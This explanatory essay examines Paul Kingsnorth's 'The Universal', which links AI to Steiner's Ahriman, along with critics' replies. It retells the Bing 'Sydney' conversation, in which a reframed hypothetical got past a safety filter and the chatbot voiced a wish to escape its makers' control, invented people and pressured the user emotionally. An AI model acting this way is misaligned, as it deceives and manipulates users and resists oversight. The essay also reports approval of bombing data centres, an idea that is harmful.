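# Paul Kingsnorth's essay "The Universal": AI, the Sydney chatbot and Rudolf Steiner's Ahriman

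## The essay and the chatbot that prompted it

"The Universal" is an essay that the English writer Paul Kingsnorth published in spring 2023 in his Substack newsletter, The Abbey of Misrule. Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, asks in it whether some spiritual being, perhaps a demonic one, is coming into the world through computers and artificial intelligence. He was responding partly to a conversation that February in which a Microsoft chatbot known as Sydney wrote to a New York Times journalist that it wanted to be alive. Kingsnorth borrowed his picture of what might be arriving from the Austrian occultist Rudolf Steiner (1861–1925), who described a spirit of matter and cold calculation called Ahriman.

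### Kingsnorth and the Machine

Kingsnorth came to the subject from environmentalism. Cocker (2026), in *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?*, writes that Kingsnorth began as a journalist at the Ecologist magazine, co-founded the Dark Mountain Project to publish stories about the natural world in a time of ecological collapse, and then retreated from both to a smallholding in Ireland. By then he was calling himself a "recovering environmentalist", a phrase he used in the title of a 2017 essay collection. His first book, *One No, Many Yeses* (2003), reported on communities that felt global capitalism was dissolving their way of life. Mere Orthodoxy's *When will the world end?* traces his preoccupation with ending worlds from that book to his dystopian novel *Alexandria*. He practised Wicca, a modern form of pagan witchcraft, before he was baptised in the Orthodox Church,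 and he discussed that journey on The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025).

Kingsnorth calls what he opposes "the Machine", meaning technological modernity, both as a system of power and control and as a tendency within people. At a London talk in May 2023, which UnHerd (2023) wrote up, he defined it as "this giant technocratic monster of a culture that we've built". D.H. Lawrence and George Orwell had used the term before him. He also described the older environmentalism in that talk as a stand against the Machine's destruction of nature, which connects his two careers. On his website he goes further and says the Machine is choking Western civilisation and remaking human beings in its image.

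Kingsnorth began the Substack in 2021 and had been making his argument for some time before he applied it to AI. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* quotes him calling the global response to Covid "pure technique, all the way down". In a reply under the original post of "The Universal", evidently his own, he corrected a reader who had taken the essay to be about AI. He said he was writing about the whole internet and that AI was "just the latest manifestation of something much bigger".

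### The versions of the essay

On Substack the essay was the first of two parts under the heading "Four Questions Concerning the Internet", followed by "The Neon God". Both parts appear to date from about April 2023. The first draws on a talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, a video of which went online on 5 April, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). The second mentions as recent news a Time article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which responded to that spring's call for a moratorium on AI development.

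Kingsnorth opens *The Neon God* on Mount Athos, the Orthodox monastic republic in Greece, where he had gone as a pilgrim and watched a monk take a smartphone out of his robes. He then discusses robot clergy, including Mindar, which recites sutras in a Kyoto temple, and BlessU-2, which a Protestant church in Germany developed to forgive sins in five languages. He complains that most religious leaders have accepted what he calls the Myth of Neutral Technology, the belief that a device is good or bad only according to its use.

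Most secular readers met the essay in the version published in July 2023 by The Free Press, an American online publication. An editor's note presents Kingsnorth as the opposing voice to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued there the day before that AI would save the world. This version probably appeared on 12 July or very close to it, because The Free Press (2023) carries reader comments from that day and Hot Air's *What rough AI beast, its hour come at last, slouches toward Google* (2023) quoted the piece on the same date.

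The Free Press text combines all four questions in one article and acknowledges a longer original on Substack. It cuts much of the religious framing, including Athos and the robot priests. It also leaves out a passage on the "throne at the heart of every culture" from which the West has removed its old god, which Aging with Dignity's *Four Big Questions About the Internet and Artificial Intelligence* quotes from the Substack text. When Kingsnorth summed up part one for his Substack readers, he used the language of Genesis, saying that the internet follows from eating the fruit of the tree of knowledge instead of the tree of life. The Free Press text doesn't mention Eden. Its readers therefore got a speculation about technology and spirits that ends with a Christian remedy, while Substack subscribers had read something closer to an argument about idolatry.

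Touchstone, a Christian magazine, ran another version the same year. The published abstract of Kingsnorth (2023), *AI Demonic*, begins with the same sentence as the Free Press article, about the internet as a disaster for the human race, but keeps the complaint against religious leaders from "The Neon God". The essay then became a chapter of *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity*. Kingsnorth (2025) announced the book's publication day in *The Abbey of Misrule* on 23 September. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) reads the chapter as linking AI with the Antichrist, whom the Free Press text never mentions. According to Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, the book's third part builds up to the Antichrist, and the fourth turns to resistance and self-discipline.

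### Kevin Roose's two hours with Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft had just added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Only a small group of testers had access. One was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who had written the week before that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On the night of Valentine's Day he opened a chat that lasted about two hours and ran to some 10,000 words, as he told The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). Two days later the Times published his account, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), and the whole transcript.

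He started by asking who he was talking to, and the chatbot introduced itself as Bing. He then asked for its internal code name, and when it declined to give one, he asked, "is it Sydney?" Microsoft had used that name during development, and it was already public. The next dozen exchanges were mild. The chatbot said it was happy with its rules. When he asked it to imagine having one new ability, it chose sight and said it would like to see the Northern Lights.

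The conversation changed with Roose's fifteenth message, which introduced the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress. Roose asked what the chatbot's shadow self was like. It first summarized Jung from a web search and expressed doubt that a mere "chat mode" had such a thing. Roose suggested that a shadow self might wish to see images or change its rules, and asked the chatbot to describe the feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The reply began with a disclaimer, "this is not the real me", and a condition, "If I have a shadow self". In the lines that made the conversation famous, the chatbot then said it was tired of its rules and the Bing team's control, and wanted to be free, independent, powerful, creative and alive.

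Roose asked which destructive acts would satisfy this self. The chatbot wrote a list, but a safety filter replaced it with a stock refusal. He rephrased the request as a hypothetical that broke no rules, and this time the list stayed on the screen. It included wiping the data on Bing's servers, hacking other websites, running fake accounts to bully and scam people, and talking users into illegal or dangerous acts. When he asked for something even darker, the filter removed that answer too, but Roose had read enough to report that it described a deadly virus, people arguing until they killed each other, and stolen nuclear codes. The chatbot asked to change the subject. When he urged it "as a friend" to go on, it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. He apologised, and it suggested that they start over.

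Roose and the chatbot moved on to its favourite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. The chatbot named an Alice, a Bob and a Carol, with surnames and funny stories about a ruined cake and an office prank. When Roose remarked that the companies' websites listed no such people, it explained that the names were aliases. He replied that this was unfair and asked how it felt. The chatbot answered that it felt bad, as though they were using it and lying to it. Soon its messages were ending with the same three questions, whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He wrote that he trusted it and liked it. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for one it had never told anyone.

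The chatbot said its secret was that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him. For much of the second hour he could not get it to change the subject. He asked about films and then programming languages, and it brought both answers back to love. When he wrote that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's dinner with his wife, it replied that the couple did not love each other and that the dinner had been boring. It acted as a search assistant again when he asked for help buying a rake, giving sensible advice on tines and handles, but in its last message of the night it again said that it wanted his love.

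Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. He worried that such systems would learn to influence people and persuade them to do harm, but he wrote that Sydney was not sentient and that the chat was a product of "earthly, computational forces".

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose the next day that the conversation was "part of the learning process", and that its length and range might have contributed to the odd replies. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), the company introduced limits on 17 February of five turns per session and 50 turns per user per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions can confuse the underlying model, so the user has to clear the context and start again. Under that cap, Roose's chat would have ended when he asked to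 see the rules, ten messages before he mentioned Jung.

Microsoft soon loosened the limits. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported a limit of six turns per session the following Tuesday, and Microsoft began testing a setting that let users choose the tone of the chat. By 8 March the limit was ten turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends (2023).

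### From the transcript to the supernatural

In the Free Press text, Kingsnorth calls the internet a disaster and declines to argue the point, writing, "I won't try to prove anything." He says he will ask what force lies behind the screens and how people can break free of it, and he warns that the answer will be supernatural. He prepares for that answer in the first two of his four questions, where he argues that ordinary explanations are inadequate.

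The essay's Question One is why digital technology feels so revolutionary. Kingsnorth answers that something has been emerging, called artificial intelligence. His main example is Sydney. He says it fantasised about nuclear warfare and destroying the internet, told Roose to leave his wife, resented its makers and wanted to break free of them. He quotes its lines about being tired and wanting to be alive, and describes the purple devil's face that followed. He presents the lines as a response to a question about what Sydney would do with no rules or filters, and does not mention Jung's shadow self. The transcript gives him the impression of "some being struggling to be born", an inhuman intelligence rising out of a structure that people are clumsily building for it.

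Kingsnorth grants that this fear is at least as old as *Frankenstein*, but he counts its age in its favour. He thinks people have long been afraid of this because technological society has long been heading towards it. The fear's age could equally count against it, since anyone who grew up with Frankenstein's monster is ready to find a monster in a chatbot transcript. Kingsnorth would reply that the fear is not confined to readers of novels, and that if AI's developers share it, ignorance of the technology cannot explain it. Over 12,000 people, including scientists and developers, had signed a public call for a moratorium on AI development, though he predicts that no moratorium will ever come. He adds that more than half of those involved in developing AI, when polled, put the chance that it will lead to human extinction at ten percent or more.

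Kingsnorth learned of the poll through Harris and Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, who had presented it to a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Much of the essay's factual material comes from their talk. *The Ai Dilemma* calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. Harris and Raskin say humanity lost that encounter, as algorithms that chose what people saw to hold their attention led to addiction, polarisation and false news. "Second contact" is with systems that create text, images and voices instead of selecting them. They call these "Golem-class" AIs, a pun on the initials of "generative large language multi-modal model" and on the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore.

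From the talk Kingsnorth takes a series of claims about what the new systems can do:

- They can imitate any voice after hearing three seconds of it.
- Systems that people had trained to communicate in English began to use Persian, "having secretly taught themselves".
- They had no theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel) in 2018, and that of a seven-year-old child by November 2022. By the next year, he suggests, they may be ahead of us.
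- They may soon be more persuasive than any known human.
- They help to build their own successors, which no earlier weapon could do. "Nukes don't make stronger nukes," he quotes Harris as saying, but AIs make stronger AIs.

Theory of mind matters more to the essay's argument than it did to the talk's. Harris and Raskin defined it as the ability to model what somebody else is thinking, and they cared about it because it makes strategy and manipulation possible. Kingsnorth describes it as the process by which one human assumes another to be conscious, and calls it "a key indicator of consciousness itself". Under his definition, a finding about what an AI can do becomes a sign that it may be conscious, and his reading of Sydney depends on this.

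Kingsnorth also disagrees with his sources about the cause, and he leaves out their remedy, though he shares their alarm. Harris and Raskin blamed a race in which a handful of companies were releasing new models as fast as possible because any firm that held back would lose, just as competition for attention had driven social media. They thought this problem of incentives could be addressed as nuclear weapons had been, with test bans and international institutions. "We can still choose which future that we want," they told the audience.

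Kingsnorth's Question Two is what impulse is making this happen, and he dismisses the economic answer in a sentence. We can tell stories about growth and efficiency, he writes, but why are people really creating things that they fear? This is the weakest argument in the first half of the essay. A race of the sort Harris and Raskin described would explain that behaviour, because each competitor can dread the outcome and still prefer not to be the one who stops. Kingsnorth does not say why this explanation is inadequate. He might answer that a race explains how fast people are building AI and not why they wanted to build it in the first place, but he doesn't make that argument.

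Kingsnorth turns instead to the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who in 1964 described each technology as an extension of some human capacity. A club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. Some inventions extend earlier ones, as the steam loom did the hand loom. Kingsnorth asks which capacity digital technology extends, and takes from McLuhan the answer that it extends consciousness. In the passage he quotes, McLuhan writes that the mechanical ages had extended the body in space, and that a century of electric technology had extended the central nervous system "in a global embrace". McLuhan saw a final phase approaching, "the technological simulation of consciousness". For Kingsnorth, this explains the sense that a line has been crossed, because machines that once took over the work of limbs are now taking over the work of minds.

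However, the quoted McLuhan passage only partly supports Kingsnorth's argument, which needs a separate, inhuman mind. McLuhan describes an extension of the human mind, in which our own "creative process of knowing" spreads to the whole of human society, as our senses and nerves had already spread through the media.

Kingsnorth turns to a supernatural explanation. He thinks Harris and Raskin speak of living in "the double exponential" because their culture has left them no language but mathematics. A rationalist, materialist culture cannot ultimately explain what is happening, he argues, because it rejects whole dimensions of reality. He writes that he understands events better when he steps outside that culture and thinks as his ancestors did. The old tales all include another realm, unseen and ungodly, and every culture has had its own names for it. He then asks what he calls the forbidden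 question: what if that is where these things are coming from?

This inference is loose. Developers admit that they don't know how a model acquired some ability, but the explanation may still turn out to be a material one. Kingsnorth has said that he is not offering proof, though, and he claims only that the older way of thinking makes better sense of what he sees. Whether it does depends on what that way of thinking can add. Several readers urged him to look for this in a lecture that Steiner gave in Zurich in 1919, and he did.

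## Steiner's Ahriman and the claim that computers give a spirit a body

Kingsnorth's third question is "What if it's not a metaphor?" He starts with the people who build AI, because he thinks they already talk as if something were arriving. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, had asked developers why they kept doing work they thought might end in calamity. Klein wrote that many of them, though not all, eventually gave an answer that sounded like the AI's own point of view. They felt a responsibility "to usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth looks up "usher", finds that it means to show or guide someone somewhere, and asks, "Which someone, exactly, is being ushered in?"

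The verb "usher" is Klein's, from his summary of many conversations, but Kingsnorth has changed the words around it in retelling the story. Later in the same article, Kingsnorth puts "ushering a new consciousness into the world" in quotation marks, though Klein wrote "intelligence". In Sayers's *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025), an interview for UnHerd, the wording is "new being".

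Kingsnorth quotes others who are more explicit, including the transhumanists Martine Rothblatt ("we are making God") and Elise Bohan ("we are building God"). Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. The futurist Kevin Kelly sees "more of God in a cell phone than in a tree frog". Ray Kurzweil of Google, asked whether God exists, says, "Not yet." He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to begin merging with them in 2045. Kingsnorth later described this belief as the creed of a rival religion. *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism* (Muehlenberg, 2026) quotes a passage from his book in which he calls transhumanism the salvation that the Machine offers and traces it to the serpent's promise in Genesis that people would be like gods.

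Building a god is different from ushering one in, though, because a god can only be ushered in if it already exists. Kingsnorth needs a god that already exists, and Steiner and one of Steiner's followers gave him a way to say that people are also building it.

### What Steiner told his audience in Zurich

Steiner (1919) described about six thousand years of history as a sequence of three incarnations, in each of which a spiritual being enters a human body, in *The Ahrimanic Deception*, a lecture he gave on 27 October of that year. He said that Lucifer came first, in China at the start of the third millennium BC, followed by Christ in Jesus of Nazareth, and that Ahriman would come last, in the West in the third millennium AD. Steiner said that "clairvoyant vision" had revealed Lucifer's incarnation to him.

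In this scheme Lucifer and Ahriman pull people in opposite directions. Lucifer stirs up fanaticism and false mysticism and lifts people out of themselves, while Ahriman makes them dry and prosaic and leads them to "the superstition of materialism". Steiner did not think people should simply shun either one. He credited Lucifer with the wisdom of the ancient world and the beauty of Greek culture, and thought it philistine to run away from these because of their origin. He thought being human mostly means keeping the balance between the two powers, which Christ helps people to do. In lectures the following month, which the Rudolf Steiner Archive's *The Influences of Lucifer and Ahriman* (1919) introduces, he compared the two powers to the scales of a balance, and said people keep the beam level by bringing something strongly Luciferic into whatever is Ahrimanic in them.

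Steiner was certain that Ahriman would come. What he left open was whether Ahriman would find people ready to follow or able to resist, and much of the lecture concerns the ways in which Ahriman gathers a following:

- People take the mathematical picture of the universe in modern science for absolute truth. Steiner compared it to a photograph of a tree from one side, which is correct but does not show the whole tree.
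- Nations, races and parties turn on one another. Each side can prove its case by strict reasoning. Marx's followers had done so, and Steiner thought a middle-class Marx could prove the opposite just as well.
- Economists and bankers govern, with the official rulers as their handymen.
- Christians rely on the Gospels alone and reject anthroposophy, or "spiritual science" as Steiner called it. He thought this was arrogance posing as humility, and that such believers were the beginning of Ahriman's flock.

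Steiner advised studying science closely while remembering that it gives only an illusion of the universe, much as someone can understand a rainbow without wanting to be rid of it. He called avoiding science "the very falsest conclusion". He also thought the Gospels needed spiritual science to deepen them.

### What Kingsnorth keeps and what he changes

Kingsnorth reports the three beings and their opposition accurately, along with Steiner's belief that Ahriman's power had been growing since the fifteenth century. However, he makes Ahriman "a being of pure matter" who appears above all in technology. Steiner's Ahriman is a spirit who draws people towards matter, and Steiner does not mention machines or electricity in the Zurich lecture Kingsnorth names. He did discuss machines elsewhere, so Kingsnorth's emphasis on technology has some basis in his work. In *Michael Martin on Ahrimanic Technology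 vs. Sophianic Tools*, Martin quotes Steiner predicting that people would see the machines they had made "gradually take on a life of their own".

Kingsnorth's most important change to Steiner's account is to Ahriman's body. Steiner said several times that Ahriman would appear "in human form", as Lucifer and Christ had. Kingsnorth writes that Ahriman was due as "a physical being", and then wonders how such a figure would manifest himself today, a question Steiner had already answered. Kingsnorth also puts the arrival at "some time around now", whereas Steiner named only the millennium.

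The essay leaves out Steiner's advice. It does not mention that he wanted people to master the science of their day, or that he would have counted a Christian content with the Gospels among Ahriman's first recruits.

In the oldest Zoroastrian hymns, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Ahriman was one of twin spirits, and neither was wicked before they made their choice. In another early text, the good god, Ahura Mazda, creates "light and the earth and all good things", so matter itself did not belong to Ahriman. When Kingsnorth calls Ahriman the personification of the age of the Machine, he is using Steiner's character, which keeps only the name and the hostility of the ancient Iranian one.

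### David Black and the electric body

Kingsnorth relies on David Black, a programmer who studied Steiner, to link Ahriman to computers. Kingsnorth describes Black's *The Computer and the Incarnation of Ahriman* as a paper from 1986, but a bookshop that sells it lists it as a book from 1981, so Kingsnorth either used a later version or got the date wrong.

By the time Black graduated from Harvard in 1972, he had written software for the oil industry and for the early ARPAnet, the research network that grew into the internet. In his introduction he admits that it took him a long time to see what such a religious idea had to do with electronics. He came to think that the division between religion and science was false, and that a person could study the relation between a spirit and a machine as objectively as anything else. In a passage that Kingsnorth quotes, Black says that working with computers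 made his thinking more exact and logical, but also "more superficial and less tolerant of ambiguity".

According to Black, Ahriman's body has two aspects. Electricity, once it existed as an independent phenomenon, was the beginning of the "substantial body", which is what the body is made of. The computer is the "formal or functional body", the arrangement that lets the substance act. Black held that Ahriman's will first appeared on earth independently with the first computer, presumably because a computer can carry out a chain of logical steps without a person guiding it. He thought the computer would become "the incarnation vehicle capable of sustaining the being of Ahriman". As computers connected to one another, they would form a single body around the world, which the spirit would then inhabit.

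Kingsnorth says that Black predicted the rise of the internet and its takeover of our minds. The first prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because Black had already worked on a network of computers. He based the second partly on what he noticed about his own thinking, and those observations may well be accurate. But even if computers make people impatient with ambiguity, it doesn't follow that a spirit is responsible.

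### The body claim

On Black's account, both groups of people Kingsnorth cites are partly right. Those who say they are building something are building the body that a spirit will use, and the developers who feel they are ushering something in are sensing that spirit.

Kingsnorth then connects Black's idea to McLuhan's extended nervous system and to Kelly's "technium", which is technology as a whole, seen as a system that organises itself and has tendencies of its own. In an August podcast from the Christian magazine Plough (2023), Kingsnorth summarised Kelly's argument in *What Technology Wants* as being that technology is using people to create itself, and that it will help them fulfil their potential before they finally replace themselves.

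In the Free Press text, Kingsnorth concludes that all of these tell "the same story". He writes that computers are "a body whose mind is in the process of developing", not just machines. In his account, the internet is its nervous system, its flesh is forming in cobalt, silicon and glass towers, and its mind grows out of what billions of people put into the network all day without having agreed to it. Mere Orthodoxy's *ai and the forces of darkness* quotes a version that ends with a line missing from the Free Press text, "The great mind is being built."

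The argument is most persuasive when it shows that a follower of Steiner, a media theorist and a Silicon Valley optimist, who hoped for very different things from technology, all saw it joining up into a whole that no individual had designed. If nobody planned this whole and nobody can stop it, "tool" is a poor word for it. Older cultures had an idea of powers that work through people who do not recognise them, and Kingsnorth thinks this describes the situation better than any materialist explanation can.

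But these writers agree much more about the body than about the mind. McLuhan describes a nervous system that belongs to humanity, and Kelly describes a technium that organises itself and does not need a spirit to enter it. Only Black, following Steiner, says a separate being enters the body, so the supernatural part of the claim depends on him.

Kingsnorth is also unclear about where the mind comes from. Drawing on Black, he describes the computer as a vehicle for a being that already exists, but shortly afterwards he describes the mind as growing out of its users' thoughts. A mind made from human thoughts would not have to come from another realm, and a demon would not need people to build it a mind. He could combine the two accounts by saying that the spirit uses human thought as material, as it uses electricity, but he never quite says this.

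### How literally he means it

In the Free Press, Kingsnorth is careful at first. "I don't buy Steiner's theology," he writes, adding that the picture of Ahriman intrigues him. Within a few paragraphs he finds it "obvious" that something is being ushered in. The Substack original is dated 13 April 2023 on his own site. In its sequel, he restated the claim more cautiously, writing that the digital infrastructure "looks unnervingly like the 'body' of some manifesting intelligence".

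Kingsnorth was more direct when speaking to fellow Christians. He told Plough that anyone who takes Christianity seriously has to believe in beings that oppose God, and that these beings will "pretty obviously" manifest themselves through technology because it holds people's attention. He repeated someone else's description of the internet as a giant Ouija board. Years earlier he had written a short story, "The Basilisk", in which the internet was a portal for things to come through, and he was no longer sure that this was fiction. He also pointed out the bitten apple on every iPhone and the $666.66 price of the first Apple computer, which add atmosphere but don't support his argument, and he allowed that these might be a coincidence or a joke.

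Kingsnorth's 2025 book, *Against the Machine*, keeps both the essay's title and the "body" sentence, as The New Atlantis confirms. According to Tyson, in *Book Review*, Kingsnorth also draws on René Guénon, a French Sufi writer whose *The Reign of Quantity and the Signs of the Times* (1945) argued that the West had come to treat only what it could measure as real. Guénon's diagnosis is similar to Steiner's but doesn't include a timetable of incarnations.

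The more important addition is prelest, the Orthodox term for spiritual delusion. Kingsnorth says that it often comes from pride and might appear in people who think they are powerful enough to "build God". They may believe they are ushering in something divine when it is "the precise opposite". Prelest explains why the builders should be so mistaken about their own work in the language of Kingsnorth's own church, without needing Ahriman. The passage that Tyson quotes is also slightly more tentative than the Free Press text. Kingsnorth wrote in the Free Press that it "seems obvious to me" that something is being ushered in, but in the book he writes "it feels to me as if".

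In September 2025 Sayers read the "body" sentence back to him. "I think that's true," Kingsnorth replied. "I'll stand by that." But he called the idea a feeling and an intuition, and said he was not trying to prove anything. He said he did not know whether the mind was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something that humans could create, though he doubted that humans could create a mind at all. Later in the conversation he said that it felt like some being was arriving, but that it might be only people's own "slightly warped" outlook taking technological form. Two months later, in *'This Is the War Against Human Nature'*, he told Douthat that there was "something very spiritually dark about the internet".

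Kingsnorth believes in literal demons, and he seriously suspects that one is at work in computers. He is less certain than the "body" sentence suggests. In 2025 he was willing to defend the sentence, but he left open nearly every question a reader would have about the mind inside the body.

### The trouble with borrowing from Steiner

An Orthodox Christian has good reason to be wary of Steiner, and prelest, or spiritual delusion, is a good name for the danger. Steiner's account of Lucifer's incarnation came from private visions. In the same lecture, he told his audience that the churches understood Christ less truly than anyone else, and that the Gospels by themselves lead only to a hallucination of Christ. If pride in one's own spiritual powers can lead to delusion, a man who claims to see further than the Gospels is clearly at risk.

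Kingsnorth says he uses Steiner's picture of Ahriman without adopting the theology behind it. Other Christians have done something similar. The Russian religious philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev also wrote about Ahriman and, according to The Center for Sophiological Studies, often returned to Steiner, sometimes to approve and sometimes to criticise. Martin, an Eastern-rite Catholic, applies the figure of Ahriman to technology. Tyson adds that Kingsnorth thinks Western Christianity is itself entangled with the Machine, which would explain why he looks for observers outside it.

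That is a reasonable defence of reading Steiner, but it weakens the essay's argument. Steiner expected Ahriman to take a body because of his visions. Without them, Ahriman illustrates what Kingsnorth already suspected but isn't further evidence for it. Kingsnorth could have made much of the same argument with the Christian idea that demons stand behind idols, which doesn't require a theory of electricity. In "The Neon God" he complains that people worship idols and fail to see "what stands behind them".

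Anthroposophists could object from the other direction, though some of them share Kingsnorth's alarm. *Spiders, Dragons and Foxes*, a page on a website about Waldorf education, quotes the anthroposophist Prokofieff as calling the computer and internet industry the most effective way to prepare for Ahriman's "imminent incarnation". Prokofieff also warned that people could not hope to redeem the internet as Steiner had thought they could redeem printing. But in this account computers prepare the way for Ahriman, as science and banking did in Steiner's. If Ahriman is going to come as a man, Kingsnorth and Black are wrong to treat computers as his arrival.

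### Technological ascesis

Kingsnorth's last question is how to live with the Machine. He calls it "our new god" and asks what refusing to worship it would look like. His answer is ascesis, the Christian practice of self-discipline or self-denial. He told Plough that the Greek word simply means exercise. He is thinking of the Desert Fathers, early Christian hermits who trained in the wilderness to fight the devil. A monk on Mount Athos had told him that anyone who became a monk to run away from society would not last five minutes.

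In its moderate form, ascesis means choosing limits and keeping to them. Kingsnorth refuses smartphones, QR codes, digital "health passports" and state-run digital currency. He uses a basic phone, turns his computer off at weekends, and avoids sat navs, smart meters and voice assistants. His family moved to Ireland as part of this effort, so that they could afford some land, teach their children at home and provide for more of their own needs. He admits that his practice is imperfect, since he is explaining it on the internet.

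The radical form is for people who decide that limits are not enough. They smash their smartphones, sell their laptops, give up the internet for good and join others in a community without screens. Kingsnorth compares them to desert hermits and the moderates to lay preachers.

Kingsnorth's choice between the two responses depends on the claim that computers give a spirit a body. Someone who thinks Ahriman is imaginary can still have good reasons, such as addiction or surveillance, to switch off the computer on a Saturday. But Kingsnorth argues that if users are supplying the mind of the thing that will replace them, supplying a little less of it is hardly an adequate response. The abstract of the Touchstone version, *AI Demonic*, rules out a moderate response to the crisis. In the Free Press text, he leaves the decision to each reader, and the life he describes as his own follows the moderate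 option.

Neither form follows Steiner, who told his listeners to meet Ahriman by learning exactly what Ahriman had to teach. Black, who wrote software while studying Steiner and later invested in technology companies, came closer. Kingsnorth asks people to judge every device by whom it serves, but he wants the judgement to end in refusal.

By 2025 he had considered going further than refusal. In the book he associates the bombing of data centres, an idea he attributes to Yudkowsky, with the "raw ascetic". When Sayers pressed him on this, he said it "would be a good idea" if the centres were developing superhuman AI, but people would only build more unless they came to see the world differently. He said he believed in non-violent direct action, which for him can include destroying a technology that threatens life as long as nobody is hurt. He could not see how to apply that principle to a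 global network with no central computer to smash, but he himself would never use an AI.

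## How believers and sceptics answered

Most of the long published answers to Kingsnorth came after he turned the essay into a chapter of *Against the Machine* in 2025, and they deal with the whole book. Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, replied to the essay itself in an article that Mere Orthodoxy had published by January 2024.

### Casey Shutt's argument from Babel

Shutt doubts that anyone will find out before the end of the world whether demons are at work in AI. He still thinks Kingsnorth has found a better way to approach the subject. In Mere Orthodoxy, he gives the claim the biblical support that the Free Press version lacks.

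Shutt starts with people whose work with AI has frightened them. Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI, told the television programme 60 Minutes that these systems "might take over". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted to bouts of "vertigo". In 2022 the artist Steph Swanson found that an image generator kept producing the same miserable, red-cheeked woman, whom she named Loab, and she considered some of the pictures too horrific to post. Shutt adds Roose's night-time conversation with Sydney, and remarks that the makers of electric cars don't share nightmares about their work. That comparison is too simple, because some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb also had troubled consciences, which can be explained without a demon.

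Shutt admits that these experiences prove nothing by themselves, and he turns to scripture. In Genesis 11 the builders of Babel use the technology of their day to protect themselves and make a name. In the next chapter God promises Abram a name and protection as a gift. Shutt takes Babel as the pattern for every attempt to get these things without God, and argues that demons always have a part in such attempts. Paul told the Ephesians that their struggle was against "cosmic powers" and not flesh and blood. In Isaiah 14 a taunt against the king of Babylon turns into the story of someone who wanted a throne above the stars, whom Shutt takes to be Satan. If demons were behind Babylon, he reasons, they can be behind a technology industry with similar ambitions. He sees signs of their involvement in how many worries about AI concern deception, from cheating students to deepfakes, because the Bible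 calls the devil the father of lies.

Much of this depends on Isaiah, and Shutt acknowledges that his reading is disputed. Interpreters since the Reformation have tended to see only an arrogant king boasting, while he sides with some of the early church fathers. He also claims less than Kingsnorth does. The spirits in his account work through human pride, as they did in Babylon, and don't need computers for a body. A Christian who accepted this account would have as much reason to suspect a demon behind an empire or a bank as behind AI. Shutt even allows that AI might develop in a way that serves God.

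### Jaron Lanier: a tool, not a creature

Shutt also had to answer Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, though Lanier wasn't responding to Kingsnorth. In *Oy, AI*, Lanier (2023) had called AI "a mystification" that hides a new kind of social collaboration, and he explained the idea at length to UnHerd the same year. He described language models as giant mash-ups of things people have made. When a chatbot gets weird with someone, he said, the explanation should be that it was parodying a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction.

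Lanier worried mainly that people who believe in the creature stop asking practical questions, because nobody knows how to regulate an alien or what would count as harm from one. He therefore refused to sign the call for a moratorium that Kingsnorth cites as a sign of the developers' fear. He compared the danger to the two crashes of the 737 Max, which he blamed on how Boeing sold the plane, withheld information and trained pilots. He suspected that many people preferred the mystical version because it "lets them off the hook".

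He also answered Kingsnorth's second question, why people build what they fear. He said developers grew up on *Star Trek* and the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, so making an AI feels like their destiny. Because most of those stories end badly for humanity, developers feel a responsibility to say that AI might too, but they keep building it.

Shutt replies that AI may well be just a tool, but a spirit could still use it. This is logically sound, since knowing what something is made of doesn't settle who is using it. But if a spirit can work through something with no intelligence of its own, then Sydney's apparent intelligence is no longer evidence of a spirit, and the case for one has to rest on scripture.

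Lanier told UnHerd that believing in another being's inner life is always a matter of faith, and he did not claim to have refuted anyone. He said he puts his faith in people because they are more likely to survive that way. He and Kingsnorth start from nearly the same observation. Kingsnorth thinks the new mind grows out of what billions of people put into the network, and Lanier thinks AI is "just made of us". Kingsnorth concludes that people should stop contributing, while Lanier concludes that companies should trace a model's output back to the people whose work went into it and pay them when the output is valuable.

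Lanier also said that the models of 2023 did not represent ideas and could only mash things up, a claim that is harder to defend now. His practical argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very capable system could be made of human work. He was still presenting his view on podcasts in 2026, according to *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026).

### Andreessen's cult charge and the Free Press readers

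The Free Press paired Kingsnorth's essay with Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which first appeared in June 2023. Andreessen (2023) was attacking people who think AI may kill everyone, and his essay was not about demons. He called the idea that a program will develop a mind of its own "a superstitious handwave" and said AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asked what would falsify the fear, said he mostly heard no answer, and concluded that concern about AI risk had become a "millenarian apocalypse cult", meaning a group that expects an upheaval which only the devout can prevent or survive.

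The critic Alan Jacobs annotated the essay line by line. He saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he pointed out that shouting "cult" does not settle whether it could. He also noticed that Andreessen described AI as mere code when others feared it, but as infinitely compassionate when he recommended it.

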